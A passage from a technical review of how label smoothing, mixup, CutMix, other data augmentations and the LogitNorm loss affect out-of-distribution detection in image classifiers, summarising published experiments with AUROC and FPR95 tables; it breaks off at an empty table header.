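The smoothed loss has the same two terms as outlier exposure, but it applies the uniform term to familiar images. On this reading, smoothing trains the network to treat its own classes partly as outliers. Outlier exposure separates familiar images from outliers because it applies the two terms to different images, whereas label smoothing applies both to the same image. The comparison suggests why the scores of familiar images fall, but it doesn't explain why the scores of novel images don't fall along with them.

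Lee and Cheon's other experiment is more informative. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns partly from the output of an already trained "teacher". The student's target is

tₖ = (1 − α) · yₖ + α · (the teacher's probability for class k)

Label smoothing is the special case of distillation in which the teacher gives every class the same probability for every image. Lee and Cheon predicted that a student would detect novelty about as well as its teacher, and it did. Students of ordinary teachers had AUROCs similar to their teachers' on all three datasets, but this is weak evidence, because two networks of the same design trained on the same images would probably score alike anyway. Stronger evidence comes from teachers that Lee and Cheon had improved with outlier exposure. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for a teacher exposed to TinyImageNet and two students that trained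 only on familiar images.

| Novel images | Teacher | Student, same design | Student, smaller DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84.3 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| Clothing | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| House numbers | 94.2 | 94.5 | 94.2 |
| Scenes | 99.99 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The TinyImageNet row is easy for the teacher, which had trained on that dataset, but the students had seen no novel images. They learned the teacher's ability from its soft targets for familiar images. The students also recovered the accuracy that the teacher had lost through outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 76.6% for the original network, 75.6% after outlier exposure and 76.8% for the student, and the student had the lowest calibration error of the three.

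So a model trained on soft targets can still be excellent at detecting novelty. How the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes seems to matter more than how much of it there is. A teacher's probabilities differ from image to image and show which wrong classes each image resembles. Label smoothing gives every image of a class the same leftover probabilities, which contain no such information. Lee and Cheon did not find a way to construct good soft targets without a teacher that already detects novelty well.

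### Which logits smoothing pushes down

Xia and colleagues explain in more detail how smoothing disturbs the order of confidence scores, although they studied misclassification detection and not novelty detection.

They start by considering a network that fits the smoothed targets perfectly. Let qₖ be the true probability that an image belongs to class k, which can be below 1 when the image is ambiguous. The network would then output (1 − α)qₖ + α/K for class k. This lowers every image's MSP but keeps the images in the same order, so a perfect fit would not harm the ranking. The harm must arise because a real network fits some images better than others.

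To see how, they compare the gradients of the two losses with respect to a logit zₖ:

- plain cross-entropy: pₖ − qₖ
- smoothed cross-entropy: pₖ − (1 − α)qₖ − α/K
- the smoothed gradient minus the plain one: α(qₖ − 1/K)

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a positive difference means that smoothing pushes the logit down compared with plain training. Xia and colleagues call this difference the suppression gradient. Its α/K part is the same for every class, so it shifts all the logits together and has no effect on the softmax. The rest is proportional to the true probability of the class. For the class that the network predicts, that is the probability that the prediction is right:

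suppression of the largest logit = α(1 − P(error) − 1/K)

Suppose a network with K = 1,000 classes is trained with smoothing strength α = 0.1 and gives two images the same MSP, but its prediction has a 95% chance of being right on the first image and a 40% chance on the second. The suppression is 0.095 for the first image and 0.040 for the second. Smoothing pushes down the more reliable prediction more than twice as hard, so the network becomes relatively less confident where it is likely to be right and relatively more confident where it is likely to be wrong. The same thing happens with ordinary training labels, where each prediction is either right or wrong, because the suppression is α(1 − 1/K) for a right prediction and −α/K, which is almost zero, for a wrong one.

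This analysis compares the gradients on a logit at one moment of training, but by the end of training the ordinary gradient will have counteracted some of the suppression. Xia and colleagues therefore checked the prediction on held-out images. In the smoothed networks, the largest logit was higher for misclassified images than for correctly classified images with the same MSP. In networks trained with plain cross-entropy, the two groups had similar logits. The researchers found this pattern in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, in a network that labels the pixels of street scenes, and in a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, which is good evidence that the imbalance remains after training.

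### Misclassified images and sketches

Xia and colleagues measured the damage using coverage, the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk, the error rate among the accepted inputs. A good confidence score keeps risk low as coverage rises. They trained every network from scratch with simple recipes, changed only the smoothing strength, and left out mixup and CutMix, which also alter the targets.

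On ImageNet, the smoothed networks made slightly fewer errors than the plain network when they accepted every image. But as coverage fell, their risk soon exceeded the plain network's, and the gap grew with the smoothing strength. When Xia and colleagues required a risk of 1%, every smoothed network had to reject almost all of its inputs. In one example from the street scenes, a plain and a smoothed network both labelled the same stretch of pavement as road, but the plain network ranked that prediction as uncertain while the smoothed one gave it high confidence.

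Smoothing also worsened the ranking of errors outside image classification, both for a small recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative and for small networks trained on tables of marketing and shopping data. These tests used a much larger smoothing strength, 0.6, and the effect was weaker on the tabular data.

In another experiment, closer to novelty detection, Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same thousand classes and accepted the 10% of images with the highest MSP. The table gives the number of errors among the accepted images.

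| Smoothing strength | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 of 7,940 | 74 of 1,148 | 90 of 8,529 | 35 of 559 |
| 0.1 | 174 of 7,422 | 296 of 1,666 | 158 of 8,229 | 102 of 859 |
| 0.2 | 225 of 6,808 | 549 of 2,280 | 196 of 7,927 | 161 of 1,161 |
| 0.3 | 258 of 6,726 | 647 of 2,362 | 254 of 7,618 | 294 of 1,470 |

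For the ResNet-50, label smoothing of 0.1 raised the number of errors from 168 to 470 and the error rate on accepted sketches from 6.4% to 17.8%. Smoothing also raised the share of sketches in the most confident tenth, from 13% without smoothing to 26% at a strength of 0.3. The transformer followed the same pattern with smaller numbers.

None of these experiments contains a novel class. The photographs and sketches all show objects that the networks were trained to classify, so the errors are misclassifications. Xia and colleagues leave the effect of smoothing on novelty detection to future work.

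### Does the argument carry over to novel classes?

The suppression gradient is computed only on training images. A novel image's logits change only because the training images change the weights that all images share. Setting qₖ to zero for every class because a novel image belongs to none of them doesn't show that novel images escape suppression, since the formula describes an update that never happens for them.

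The drop in a novel image's largest logit therefore depends on how much the image shares with the training classes. A dog that activates the same features as a cat will lose about as much as a cat does. An image that activates few of the features that smoothing altered may lose much less. The gradient argument makes it plausible that familiar images lose more, but does not prove it. The sketches give some support, because they rose in the ranking relative to the photographs even though they were also absent from training.

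There is also reason to expect the opposite for some images. A familiar image that the network misclassifies should receive a low score in misclassification detection but a high score in novelty detection, because it is familiar. If smoothing leaves the logits of misclassified images relatively high, that hurts misclassification detection but helps separate those images from novel ones. Xiong and colleagues warn against inferring one result from the other, citing earlier work by Fei Zhu and colleagues in which methods that were good at novelty detection were often bad at detecting misclassifications. The effect of smoothing on novelty detection therefore has to be measured on novel images.

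### When a fall in logits lowers AUROC

In their ImageNet-200 experiment, Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and mixup lowered the largest logit by a larger percentage on familiar images than on novel ones. Random erasing and TrivialAugment barely changed it on either group. They also gave two propositions to explain the effect of smoothing and mixup.

According to one proposition, a single training step with the smoothed loss raises the largest logit by less than a step with the plain loss from the same network. The shortfall is proportional to α(1 − 1/K), the same expression that Xia and colleagues derived for a correct prediction. The proof depends on strong simplifications. It covers only one step, and it treats the class with the largest logit as the right class. For a misclassified image, the expression becomes −α/K and the inequality reverses. The proof also neglects the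 gradients of the other logits on the grounds that they are much smaller. That is reasonable when the remaining probability is spread over many classes, but not when a single rival class holds most of it, since the gradients of all the logits add up to zero.

The other proposition links falling logits to AUROC. Suppose smoothing reduces the largest logit of every familiar image by a fraction r(F) and that of every novel image by a fraction r(N). A familiar image with original score s(F) then outranks a novel image with original score s(N) if

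s(F) · (1 − r(F)) / (1 − r(N)) ≥ s(N)

If r(F) is larger than r(N), the factor on the left is below 1. This affects the ranking in the same way as shrinking all the familiar scores and leaving the novel ones alone, so a novel image may move above a familiar one, but a familiar image can't move above a novel one. The AUROC therefore stays the same or falls, and the fall grows as the factor gets smaller.

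If two familiar images have largest logits of 10 and 12 and two novel images have largest logits of 7 and 8.5, both familiar images score higher than both novel ones, so the AUROC is 1.00.

| Effect of smoothing | Familiar | Novel | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 12 | 7, 8.5 | 1.00 |
| Both groups fall by 40% | 6, 7.2 | 4.2, 5.1 | 1.00 |
| Familiar fall by 40%, novel by 20% | 6, 7.2 | 5.6, 6.8 | .75 |

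In the last row, the familiar image at 6 has dropped below the novel image at 6.8, so one of the four pairs is in the wrong order. Detection is worse even though the novel images also have lower logits than before.

This proposition requires the largest logits of familiar images to be non-negative, which Xiong and colleagues confirmed on ImageNet-200. It also assumes that all the images in a group lose the same fraction. Xiong and colleagues extend the proof to varying fractions if the smallest fraction lost by any familiar image is greater than the largest lost by any novel one. Real images are unlikely to meet this strict condition, so the proposition is best read as describing the average tendency.

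Neither proposition proves that novel logits fall by a smaller fraction than familiar ones. The first applies to images in the training set, and the second assumes this difference. The evidence for it comes only from the measurement on ImageNet-200.

The ceiling on the logit gap may explain this. It most affects images that would otherwise have very large gaps, and most of these are familiar. A novel image with a modest gap is already below the ceiling. Krumpl and colleagues observed something compatible with this in their ResNet-50s, where heavy regularisation, including mixup, CutMix and the v2 recipe, narrowed the range of largest logits and made familiar and novel images overlap more. However, their comparison doesn't isolate label smoothing.

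### Later tests of smoothing alone

Stronger smoothing lowers the ceiling further, so if the ceiling were the only cause, detection would get steadily worse as smoothing increased. Xiong and colleagues trained the ImageNet-200 network at several smoothing strengths and scored it with MLS. The table lists their results and the gap ceiling that the formula above gives for 200 classes.

| Strength | Gap ceiling | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%), mean of near and far |
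|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 86.9 | 84.0 |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 86.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 86.5 | 84.7 |
| 0.95 | 2.4 | 75.3 | 81.3 |

Xiong and colleagues say that stronger label smoothing causes larger drops in AUROC, but AUROC in their results rises slightly between strengths of 0.1 and 0.5. A strength of 0.1 already lowers it by three points, and only the extreme setting, which also ruins accuracy, does clearly more damage. Lee and Cheon instead reported a steady decline on smaller images, but in both experiments every tested strength harmed detection. Reducing the strength from 0.5 to 0.1 is therefore unlikely to restore detection, at least on data like ImageNet-200.

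The size of the drop varies a good deal between datasets. With a strength of 0.1 and MLS as the score, Xiong and colleagues report these changes for CIFAR-trained ResNet-18s, in percent:

| Training set | Accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 → 95.2 | 87.5 → 82.1 | 91.1 → 86.1 | 61 → 94 | 42 → 85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 → 77.8 | 81.1 → 80.4 | 79.7 → 78.4 | 55 → 58 | 57 → 61 |

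After smoothing, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images also accepts 94% of the near novel ones, so the detector is almost useless at that setting. In another table in the same paper, the CIFAR-10 results for smoothing and mixup are swapped. If that version is right, smoothing lowered near AUROC by 3.1 points and far AUROC by 2.2 points, and still raised FPR95 by about 15 points on each. On CIFAR-100 the losses are around one point, small enough that differences between training runs might account for part of them. ImageNet-200 falls between the two, with losses of two to four points.

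The effect of smoothing also depends on the score. On ImageNet-200, smoothing lowered the average AUROC by 4.5 points for the energy score, 3.0 for MLS and 2.1 for GEN, which measures how spread out the softmax probabilities are. The KNN score, which is based on distances, lost less than half a point. In some settings smoothing helps distance scores. In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) usually got better detection from nearest-neighbour distances in small networks after training with a smoothing strength of 0.1. They attribute this to smoothing pulling the features of familiar images together faster than it pulls in those of novel images. All of these novelty results come from image classifiers.

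### The TinyImageNet exception

The main evidence that label smoothing can help comes from Vaze and colleagues, whose 20-class TinyImageNet network gained 4.6 points of AUROC when they added it. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is an average over five choices of familiar and novel classes and is several times the spread they report across such choices for a plain network on this dataset.

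Higher accuracy explains little of the gain. Smoothing added 1.7 points of accuracy, which would raise AUROC by less than half a point if its only effect were to reduce the number of misclassified familiar images. Vaze and colleagues' theory, based on the growing feature length of recognised images, does not explain the gain either. A smoothed loss stops rewarding longer features once the gap reaches its ceiling, so under that theory smoothing should have made detection worse.

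Several features of the experiment might account for the difference, and other results cast doubt on some of them:

- The network had only 20 classes to learn. But smoothing caused its largest drop in Xiong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, which has ten.
- The network was small, with nine convolutional layers and 128 features. Lee and Cheon's Wide ResNet was also small, and smoothing made it worse.
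- The novel images were all near, since they came from the other 180 classes of the same collection. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, near AUROC fell on all three datasets.
- The strength was 0.9, not 0.1. For 20 classes this means a target of .145 for the right class and .045 for each of the others, and a gap ceiling of only 1.2.

The most obvious difference is the extreme smoothing strength, but that can't be the full explanation, because a strength of 0.95 on ImageNet-200 lowered both accuracy and AUROC. The amount of data may matter more. TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, so the network trained on at most 10,000 images for 600 epochs. Plain cross-entropy can overfit badly in those conditions, and heavy smoothing may have improved the features enough to outweigh the damage to the logits. Smoothing also raised accuracy on the familiar classes by more than it did in any of Xiong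 and colleagues' tests, which is consistent with this explanation. It is still a conjecture, because nobody has trained this network at a range of strengths and measured how the logits of familiar and novel images change.

Vaze and colleagues' evidence that label smoothing helps detection comes only from TinyImageNet. Their tuning selected no smoothing for every other standard dataset, so their MLS results on those datasets come from networks trained without it.

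## Which data augmentations help novelty detection and which harm it?

Data augmentation that changes only the image usually does little harm to novelty detection and sometimes helps it. Augmentation that also changes the label, such as mixup and CutMix, usually makes detection from logits worse. Both patterns have exceptions, and early results on mixup and CutMix conflicted partly because the experiments used different detection scores, augmentation strengths and novel inputs. All the detection results below come from image classifiers.

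### How mixup and CutMix change the target

Mixup blends two training images, A and B, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x = λ · x(A) + (1 − λ) · x(B)

y = λ · y(A) + (1 − λ) · y(B)

CutMix, which Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) proposed in *CutMix*, pastes a rectangle from image B onto image A:

x = M ⊙ x(A) + (1 − M) ⊙ x(B)

y = λ · y(A) + (1 − λ) · y(B)

M is a mask that equals 1 where image A stays visible and 0 inside the rectangle, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ is the share of the area that comes from A. With λ = .75 and images of 224 by 224 pixels, the rectangle measures 112 by 112. If A shows a dog and B a cat, the target under either method is .75 dog and .25 cat.

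Both methods draw λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α sets the strength. The larger of the two shares averages about .90 when α is 0.2, .75 when α is 1, and .59 when α is 10. At α = 0.2, mixup therefore takes about as much probability from the main class as label smoothing does at its usual strength of 0.1. Xiong and colleagues tested several strengths on ImageNet-200 with MLS as the score. Their plain network had an accuracy of 86.4% and an average AUROC of 87.0% across near and far novelty.

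| α | Mixup: accuracy (%) | Mixup: AUROC (%) | CutMix: accuracy (%) | CutMix: AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 83.9 |
| 1 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 85.9 | 81.6 |

Detection got worse as either method got stronger. Weak mixup lowered AUROC by only half a point, while label smoothing of 0.1 lowered it by three points on the same network. This fits Lee and Cheon's distillation results, in which soft targets did no harm when the leftover probability carried information about the image. Mixup assigns the leftover probability to a class that is in the picture. The drop may also be small because many blends at this strength consist almost entirely of one image, with nearly all of the label on that image's class.

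CutMix harmed novelty detection more than mixup did at every strength, although both soften the label to the same degree. This may be because the pasted rectangle can contain only background, in which case the target assigns probability to a class that the image does not show.

### Blended images as stand-ins for novel ones

Xiong and colleagues also explain the harm by treating blended images as substitutes for novel ones. They blended pairs of familiar images, raised the second image's share from zero to one half, and used MLS to compare the blends with familiar and with novel images. As the share rose, the blends became easier to tell from familiar images and harder to tell from novel ones, and at one half they scored much like novel images.

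When Xiong and colleagues added mixup to training, familiar images became harder to tell apart from blended ones. Blended images score much like novel images, so the researchers infer that mixup also brings the scores of familiar and novel images closer together. This inference relies on the resemblance between blended and novel images, but it agrees with the drop in AUROC that they measured.

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) propose an explanation in *RegMixup* for why the scores converge. Because a random λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, a network trained with mixup almost never sees an unblended image, and it learns to give softened probabilities for every input, including familiar ones. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and blended a thousand pairs of images from different classes in 20 proportions. They then computed the entropy of each output, which is high when the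 probability is spread over several classes. The plain network had low entropy for all the blends, so it was confident even when the two images were mixed equally. The mixup network had higher entropy almost everywhere, including on nearly unblended images.

Low confidence on familiar images cannot be the whole explanation, since lowering every score equally would leave the AUROC unchanged. The temperatures that Pinto and colleagues fitted to each network are further evidence. A temperature divides the logits so that confidence matches accuracy, and a value below 1 means that the network was underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the two mixup networks had temperatures of 0.73 and 0.82. On CIFAR-100, they had temperatures of 1.09 and 1.21, so they were still somewhat overconfident, yet mixup lowered the AUROC in five of the six comparisons there.

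Detectors usually separate novel images from correctly classified familiar images better than from misclassified ones. Krumpl and colleagues found that this gap almost disappeared for every detector when the networks were trained with mixup or CutMix. This suggests that these methods mainly lower the scores of images that the network classifies well, as Xia and colleagues found for label smoothing.

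### Training on blended and ordinary images together

If the trouble is that mixup networks see no ordinary images, one remedy is to put them back. RegMixup, the method that Pinto and colleagues propose, adds the mixup loss to the ordinary one:

loss = CE(p(x), y) + η · CE(p(x̃), ỹ)

CE is the cross-entropy, x is an ordinary training image with label y, and x̃ is a blended image with blended label ỹ. Pinto and colleagues set η to 1, so the two terms have equal weight. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as with the plain loss.

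The added term also changes which mixing strength, α, works best. When Pinto and colleagues tuned α for accuracy, plain mixup did best at 0.3 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.1 on ImageNet, while RegMixup did best at 10 or 20. With α that high, most blends are nearly even mixtures that look unlike any ordinary image, and their targets split the probability almost equally between two classes. The network therefore learns to be confident on ordinary images and uncertain on strange ones. Outlier exposure creates the same contrast with real novel images. In the entropy test, networks trained with RegMixup had low entropy on nearly pure images and high entropy on the blends in between.

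Pinto and colleagues measured AUROC, usually using the entropy of the softmax output as the score. The table gives their results, in percent, for a Wide ResNet on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Familiar | Novel | Plain | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.6 | 83.2 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.0 | 87.5 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86.4 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
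| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 79.7 | 78.7 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 81.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.1 |

Mixup raised accuracy on all three datasets and lowered AUROC in every row. RegMixup was the most accurate of the three networks and had the highest AUROC throughout. Its AUROC gains over the plain network were large for house numbers with CIFAR-100, but at most one point when one CIFAR dataset served as the novel data for the other. All three networks did barely better than chance on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to mislead ResNet-50s.

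Later tests give more support to RegMixup as a fix for mixup than as an improvement on plain training. With MLS as the score, Xiong and colleagues found that RegMixup gained 1 to 3 points over the plain network on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, it matched the plain network's AUROC of 87.0% and was about a point more accurate, but only at an α of 10. At 0.2 and 1, its AUROC was 81.5% and 82.1%. The result at 0.2 is five points below that of ordinary mixup at the same strength, which is hard to explain if training on ordinary images as well helps. The two sets of runs may have differed in some other way, such as the use of CutMix.

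The same paper's comparison of RegMixup with mixup on ImageNet-200 needs correcting. It lists an average AUROC of 84.0% for mixup, but that row is identical to the paper's label smoothing results elsewhere. Other tables list 86.5% for mixup, or 85.1% when it is combined with CutMix. RegMixup's advantage over mixup on this dataset is therefore between half a point and two points, not three.

### Why early papers reported gains

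Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) reported in *On Mixup Training* that mixup improves novelty detection. They trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and tested it on unseen ImageNet classes and on random noise. Pinto and colleagues point out that their own results contradict this finding. On CIFAR-100, the CutMix paper reported large improvements from CutMix and very large declines from mixup.

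The table compares AUROCs from these papers and from the ImageNet-200 experiment. In the CIFAR-100 photograph rows, each AUROC is an average over the novel datasets that the paper used.

| Study | Familiar data | Score | Novel inputs | Mixup α | Plain | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | STL-10 | MSP | Unseen ImageNet classes | 0.4 | 80.6 | 83.3 | – |
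| Thulasidasan and colleagues | STL-10 | MSP | Gaussian noise | 0.4 | 73.3 | 95.9 | – |
| Yun and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | MSP | Five sets of photographs | 1 | 86.2 | 64.1 | 92.3 |
| Yun and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | MSP | Gaussian noise | 1 | 90.7 | 23.4 | 99.7 |
| Pinto and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Entropy | Three sets of photographs | 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 | – |
| Xiong and colleagues | ImageNet-200 | MLS | Near and far | 1 | 87.0 | 84.7 | 82.5 |

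Results differ most between experiments when the novel images are random noise. Mixup raised the AUROC against Gaussian noise to 96% in one experiment and cut it to 23% in another. Against uniform noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely, Yun and colleagues' mixup network had an AUROC of 0.8%, so nearly every noise image scored above nearly every familiar one. How a network responds to noise seems to depend on details of its training that have little effect on how it responds to novel photographs.

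Augmentation strength explains some of the remaining differences. On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered novelty detection scores by 22 points at an α of 1 and by about one point at 0.3. The two experiments also used different networks and different novel data, but the direction matches the ImageNet-200 results.

The gain of 2.7 points on unseen ImageNet classes comes from one network trained on one dataset, STL-10, and Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge that their test was limited. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. With so few, mixup may have improved the features enough to outweigh the damage to the scores, as heavy label smoothing may have done on TinyImageNet. This is a conjecture, since the experiment didn't vary the amount of data.

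The gain from CutMix is harder to explain. It appeared on all seven novel datasets, including the five sets of photographs. *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2020) also reports a gain, but it almost certainly describes the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. It gives the detector's error rate at the best threshold as 18.1% for the plain network, 11.0% for CutMix and 39.1% for mixup. The two papers share most of their authors and use the same network and seven novel datasets, and the average detection accuracies in the CutMix paper imply the same three error rates to within rounding.

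Chun and colleagues' other results show that the gain is fragile. When they combined CutMix with ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the network's layers during training, the error rate rose to 19.8%, no better than ShakeDrop alone. Only four of the 15 combinations of regularisers they tried had a lower error rate than the plain network, and two of those contained CutMix.

The choice of score also contributes to the conflict. Yun and colleagues used MSP, while Xiong and colleagues mostly used MLS, and softmax-based scores lose less from label-changing augmentation. On ImageNet-200, mixup and CutMix together lowered AUROC by 1.4 points for GEN (which uses the softmax probabilities), 1.9 for MLS and 2.6 for energy. Because AUROC fell with all three scores, the choice of score alone can't explain the gain on CIFAR-100. No experiment has isolated whether the network, the dataset or the choice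 of novel images explains the rest of the difference.

Comparing an MSP figure from one paper with an MLS figure from another can give a badly wrong estimate of an augmentation's effect. Switching from torchvision's v1 recipe to v2 lowers ResNet-50's far AUROC by 3.7 points with MSP and 13.1 with MLS. Comparing the v1 network's MSP figure with the v2 network's MLS figure would give a loss of 8.7 points, which is wrong for both scores.

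### Augmentations that change only the image

Label-preserving augmentations change an image in different ways but keep its label. RandAugment applies a few randomly chosen alterations, such as a rotation or a change of brightness. AugMix applies several chains of alterations to an image and blends the results with the original. StyleAugment changes textures but keeps shapes. PixMix blends an image with fractals and other synthetic patterns.

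According to Xiong and colleagues, the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark found that RandAugment, StyleAugment and AugMix improve both accuracy and novelty detection. Krumpl and colleagues tested the same three methods on ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and found much smaller effects, averaged over all their detectors and novel datasets.

| Augmentation | Label changes? | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
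|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | no | 76.2 | 89.1 | 42.1 |
| AugMix | no | 77.6 | 89.7 | 40.8 |
| AutoAugment | no | 77.5 | 89.5 | 40.2 |
| RandAugment | no | 77.7 | 88.8 | 43.2 |
| StyleAugment | no | 74.7 | 88.4 | 43.9 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | no | 77.4 | 88.1 | 44.6 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | no | 78.2 | 87.3 | 46.5 |
| RegMixup | for the blended copies | 76.7 | 88.1 | 45.9 |
| Mixup | yes | 77.6 | 84.1 | 52.9 |
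| CutMix | yes | 78.6 | 79.7 | 58.9 |

All the networks in the table trained with label-preserving augmentations are within two points of the original recipe's AUROC, while mixup is five points below it and CutMix more than nine. AugMix is the best of the label-preserving augmentations, but it is only 0.6 points above the original recipe. Each row is a single network, and the networks were trained for different numbers of epochs, so a gap this small is weak evidence of a real difference.

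PixMix, like mixup, blends each training image with another picture, but it keeps the original label. It lost one to two points, while mixup lost five. The comparison isn't exact, since PixMix blends in synthetic patterns and mixup blends in photographs from other classes, but it suggests that the blended label causes most of the harm. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup's calibration benefit also depends on the blended label. The benefit disappeared when they blended images but gave each blend the unsoftened label of the image with the larger share. They did not report novelty detection for those networks.

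*IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) gives a related argument for keeping labels unchanged. A blend of two images can look like a real image of some class but carry a different, blended label, which is called manifold intrusion. The paper's method mixes photographs with fractals and keeps the original label. The argument is about accuracy and robustness in general, so it gives a reason to expect problems from blended labels but doesn't show how much they harm novelty detection.

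Label-preserving augmentation can greatly improve novelty detection on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, Xiong and colleagues found that TrivialAugment cut the FPR95 of MLS from 61% to 32% on near novelty and from 42% to 20% on far novelty. Random erasing raised AUROC by about one point on both near and far novelty. On CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment and random erasing each raised far AUROC by around three points and changed near AUROC by less than one.

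The gains from label-preserving augmentations do not make up for the harm from label-changing ones in the same recipe. On ImageNet-200, training with label smoothing, mixup and CutMix gave an average AUROC of 83.3%. Adding random erasing and TrivialAugment lowered it slightly, to 82.8%.

Some augmentations that leave the label alone do hurt detection:

- Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, lowered Yun and colleagues' AUROC on CIFAR-100 for all seven novel datasets. The loss averaged two points on photographs, but on the two kinds of noise the AUROC fell from about 90% to 36% and 24%.
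- AugMix lowered the AUROC against house numbers from 96.0% to 91.3% for Pinto and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, although it raised it against CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.
- Training on ImageNet pictures with a kind of noise borrowed from image generators cost Krumpl and colleagues' network nine points of accuracy and five points of AUROC.

Krumpl and colleagues' figures also hint that it matters whether the training set includes ordinary images. A network trained only on pictures with altered textures had a mean AUROC four points below that of one trained on both altered and ordinary pictures. The gap between mixup and RegMixup, which adds ordinary images to mixup, is the same size. The texture comparison is harder to interpret because accuracy also rose, from 60% to 77%, when ordinary pictures were included. Still, it suggests that the effect of augmentation depends not only on whether it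 changes labels but also on how far the training images as a whole differ from those the network will meet in use.

### The best augmentation depends on the detector

The best training method can differ from one detector to another, which averages over many detectors hide. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found this when comparing nine detectors on ResNet-50s trained in different ways, including on stylised images, with AugMix, with AutoAugment and with added noise. For example, GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients, did better than ViM, which combines features and logits, on the network trained with added noise, but worse than ViM on the AutoAugment network.

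MSP and KNN both did best on a network trained by MEAL V2, a distillation method rather than an augmentation. That result partly reflects how Zhu and colleagues define success. They argue that a detector should reject any input the classifier gets wrong, so in their error rate they count a familiar image as one to keep if the classifier gets it right, even when it is blurred or stylised, and as one to reject otherwise. Four of their eight test sets contain only familiar classes. A more accurate network makes fewer mistakes on these, and the MEAL V2 network was over 80% accurate. The rankings therefore mix novelty detection with misclassification detection.

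Under the usual definition of novelty detection, Krumpl and colleagues found that the particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with about 10% for differences between networks and 7% for differences between detectors. A developer who has already chosen a detector therefore learns more from testing augmentations with that detector than from ranking them by their average AUROC across many detectors.

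## How much does the loss function matter?

Changing the loss function can greatly improve novelty detection on small image collections, but no alternative consistently beats cross-entropy when both networks use the same score and are about equally accurate. The largest gains come on CIFAR-10 and on far novelty. On near novelty with a hundred or more classes, most alternatives only match cross-entropy or do worse. Apart from one experiment with text, the evidence comes from image classifiers.

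### How cross-entropy lengthens the logits

Guo and colleagues observed that once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy loss by raising its confidence. Most alternatives to cross-entropy try to prevent this. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the length of the logit vector z, written ‖z‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The predicted class depends only on the direction of z, so stretching z raises the confidence without changing the prediction.

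For example, logits of 8, 4 and 1 have a length of 9. They give an MSP of .981 and, if the top class is right, a loss of .019. Doubling all three leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the MSP to .9997 and lowers the loss to .0003.

Wei and colleagues measured the average length of the logit vector in a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. It grew during training both for familiar images and for photographs of house numbers, which the network had never seen, reaching 12.8 for the familiar images and 10.9 for the novel ones. At those lengths, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is often close to 1 for both groups. The maximum logit score (MLS) still reflects the difference, which is why Vaze and colleagues preferred it.

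### LogitNorm

The loss that Wei and colleagues propose, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their length before the softmax. With y as the right class,

loss = −log [ exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / (τ‖z‖)) ]

The temperature τ is a small constant, 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Doubling every logit no longer changes the loss because it also doubles ‖z‖, so training can lower the loss only by changing the direction of z. LogitNorm normalises the logits only during training and computes the score from the raw logits, whereas test-time logit normalisation divides the logits of an already trained network.

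Wei and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, adding a penalty proportional to ‖z‖ to the cross-entropy loss. The table compares the three losses on CIFAR-10, with MSP as the score. FPR95 and AUROC are averages over six far-novelty datasets, and the lengths are for CIFAR-10 images and house numbers.

| Loss | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Logit length, familiar | Logit length, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
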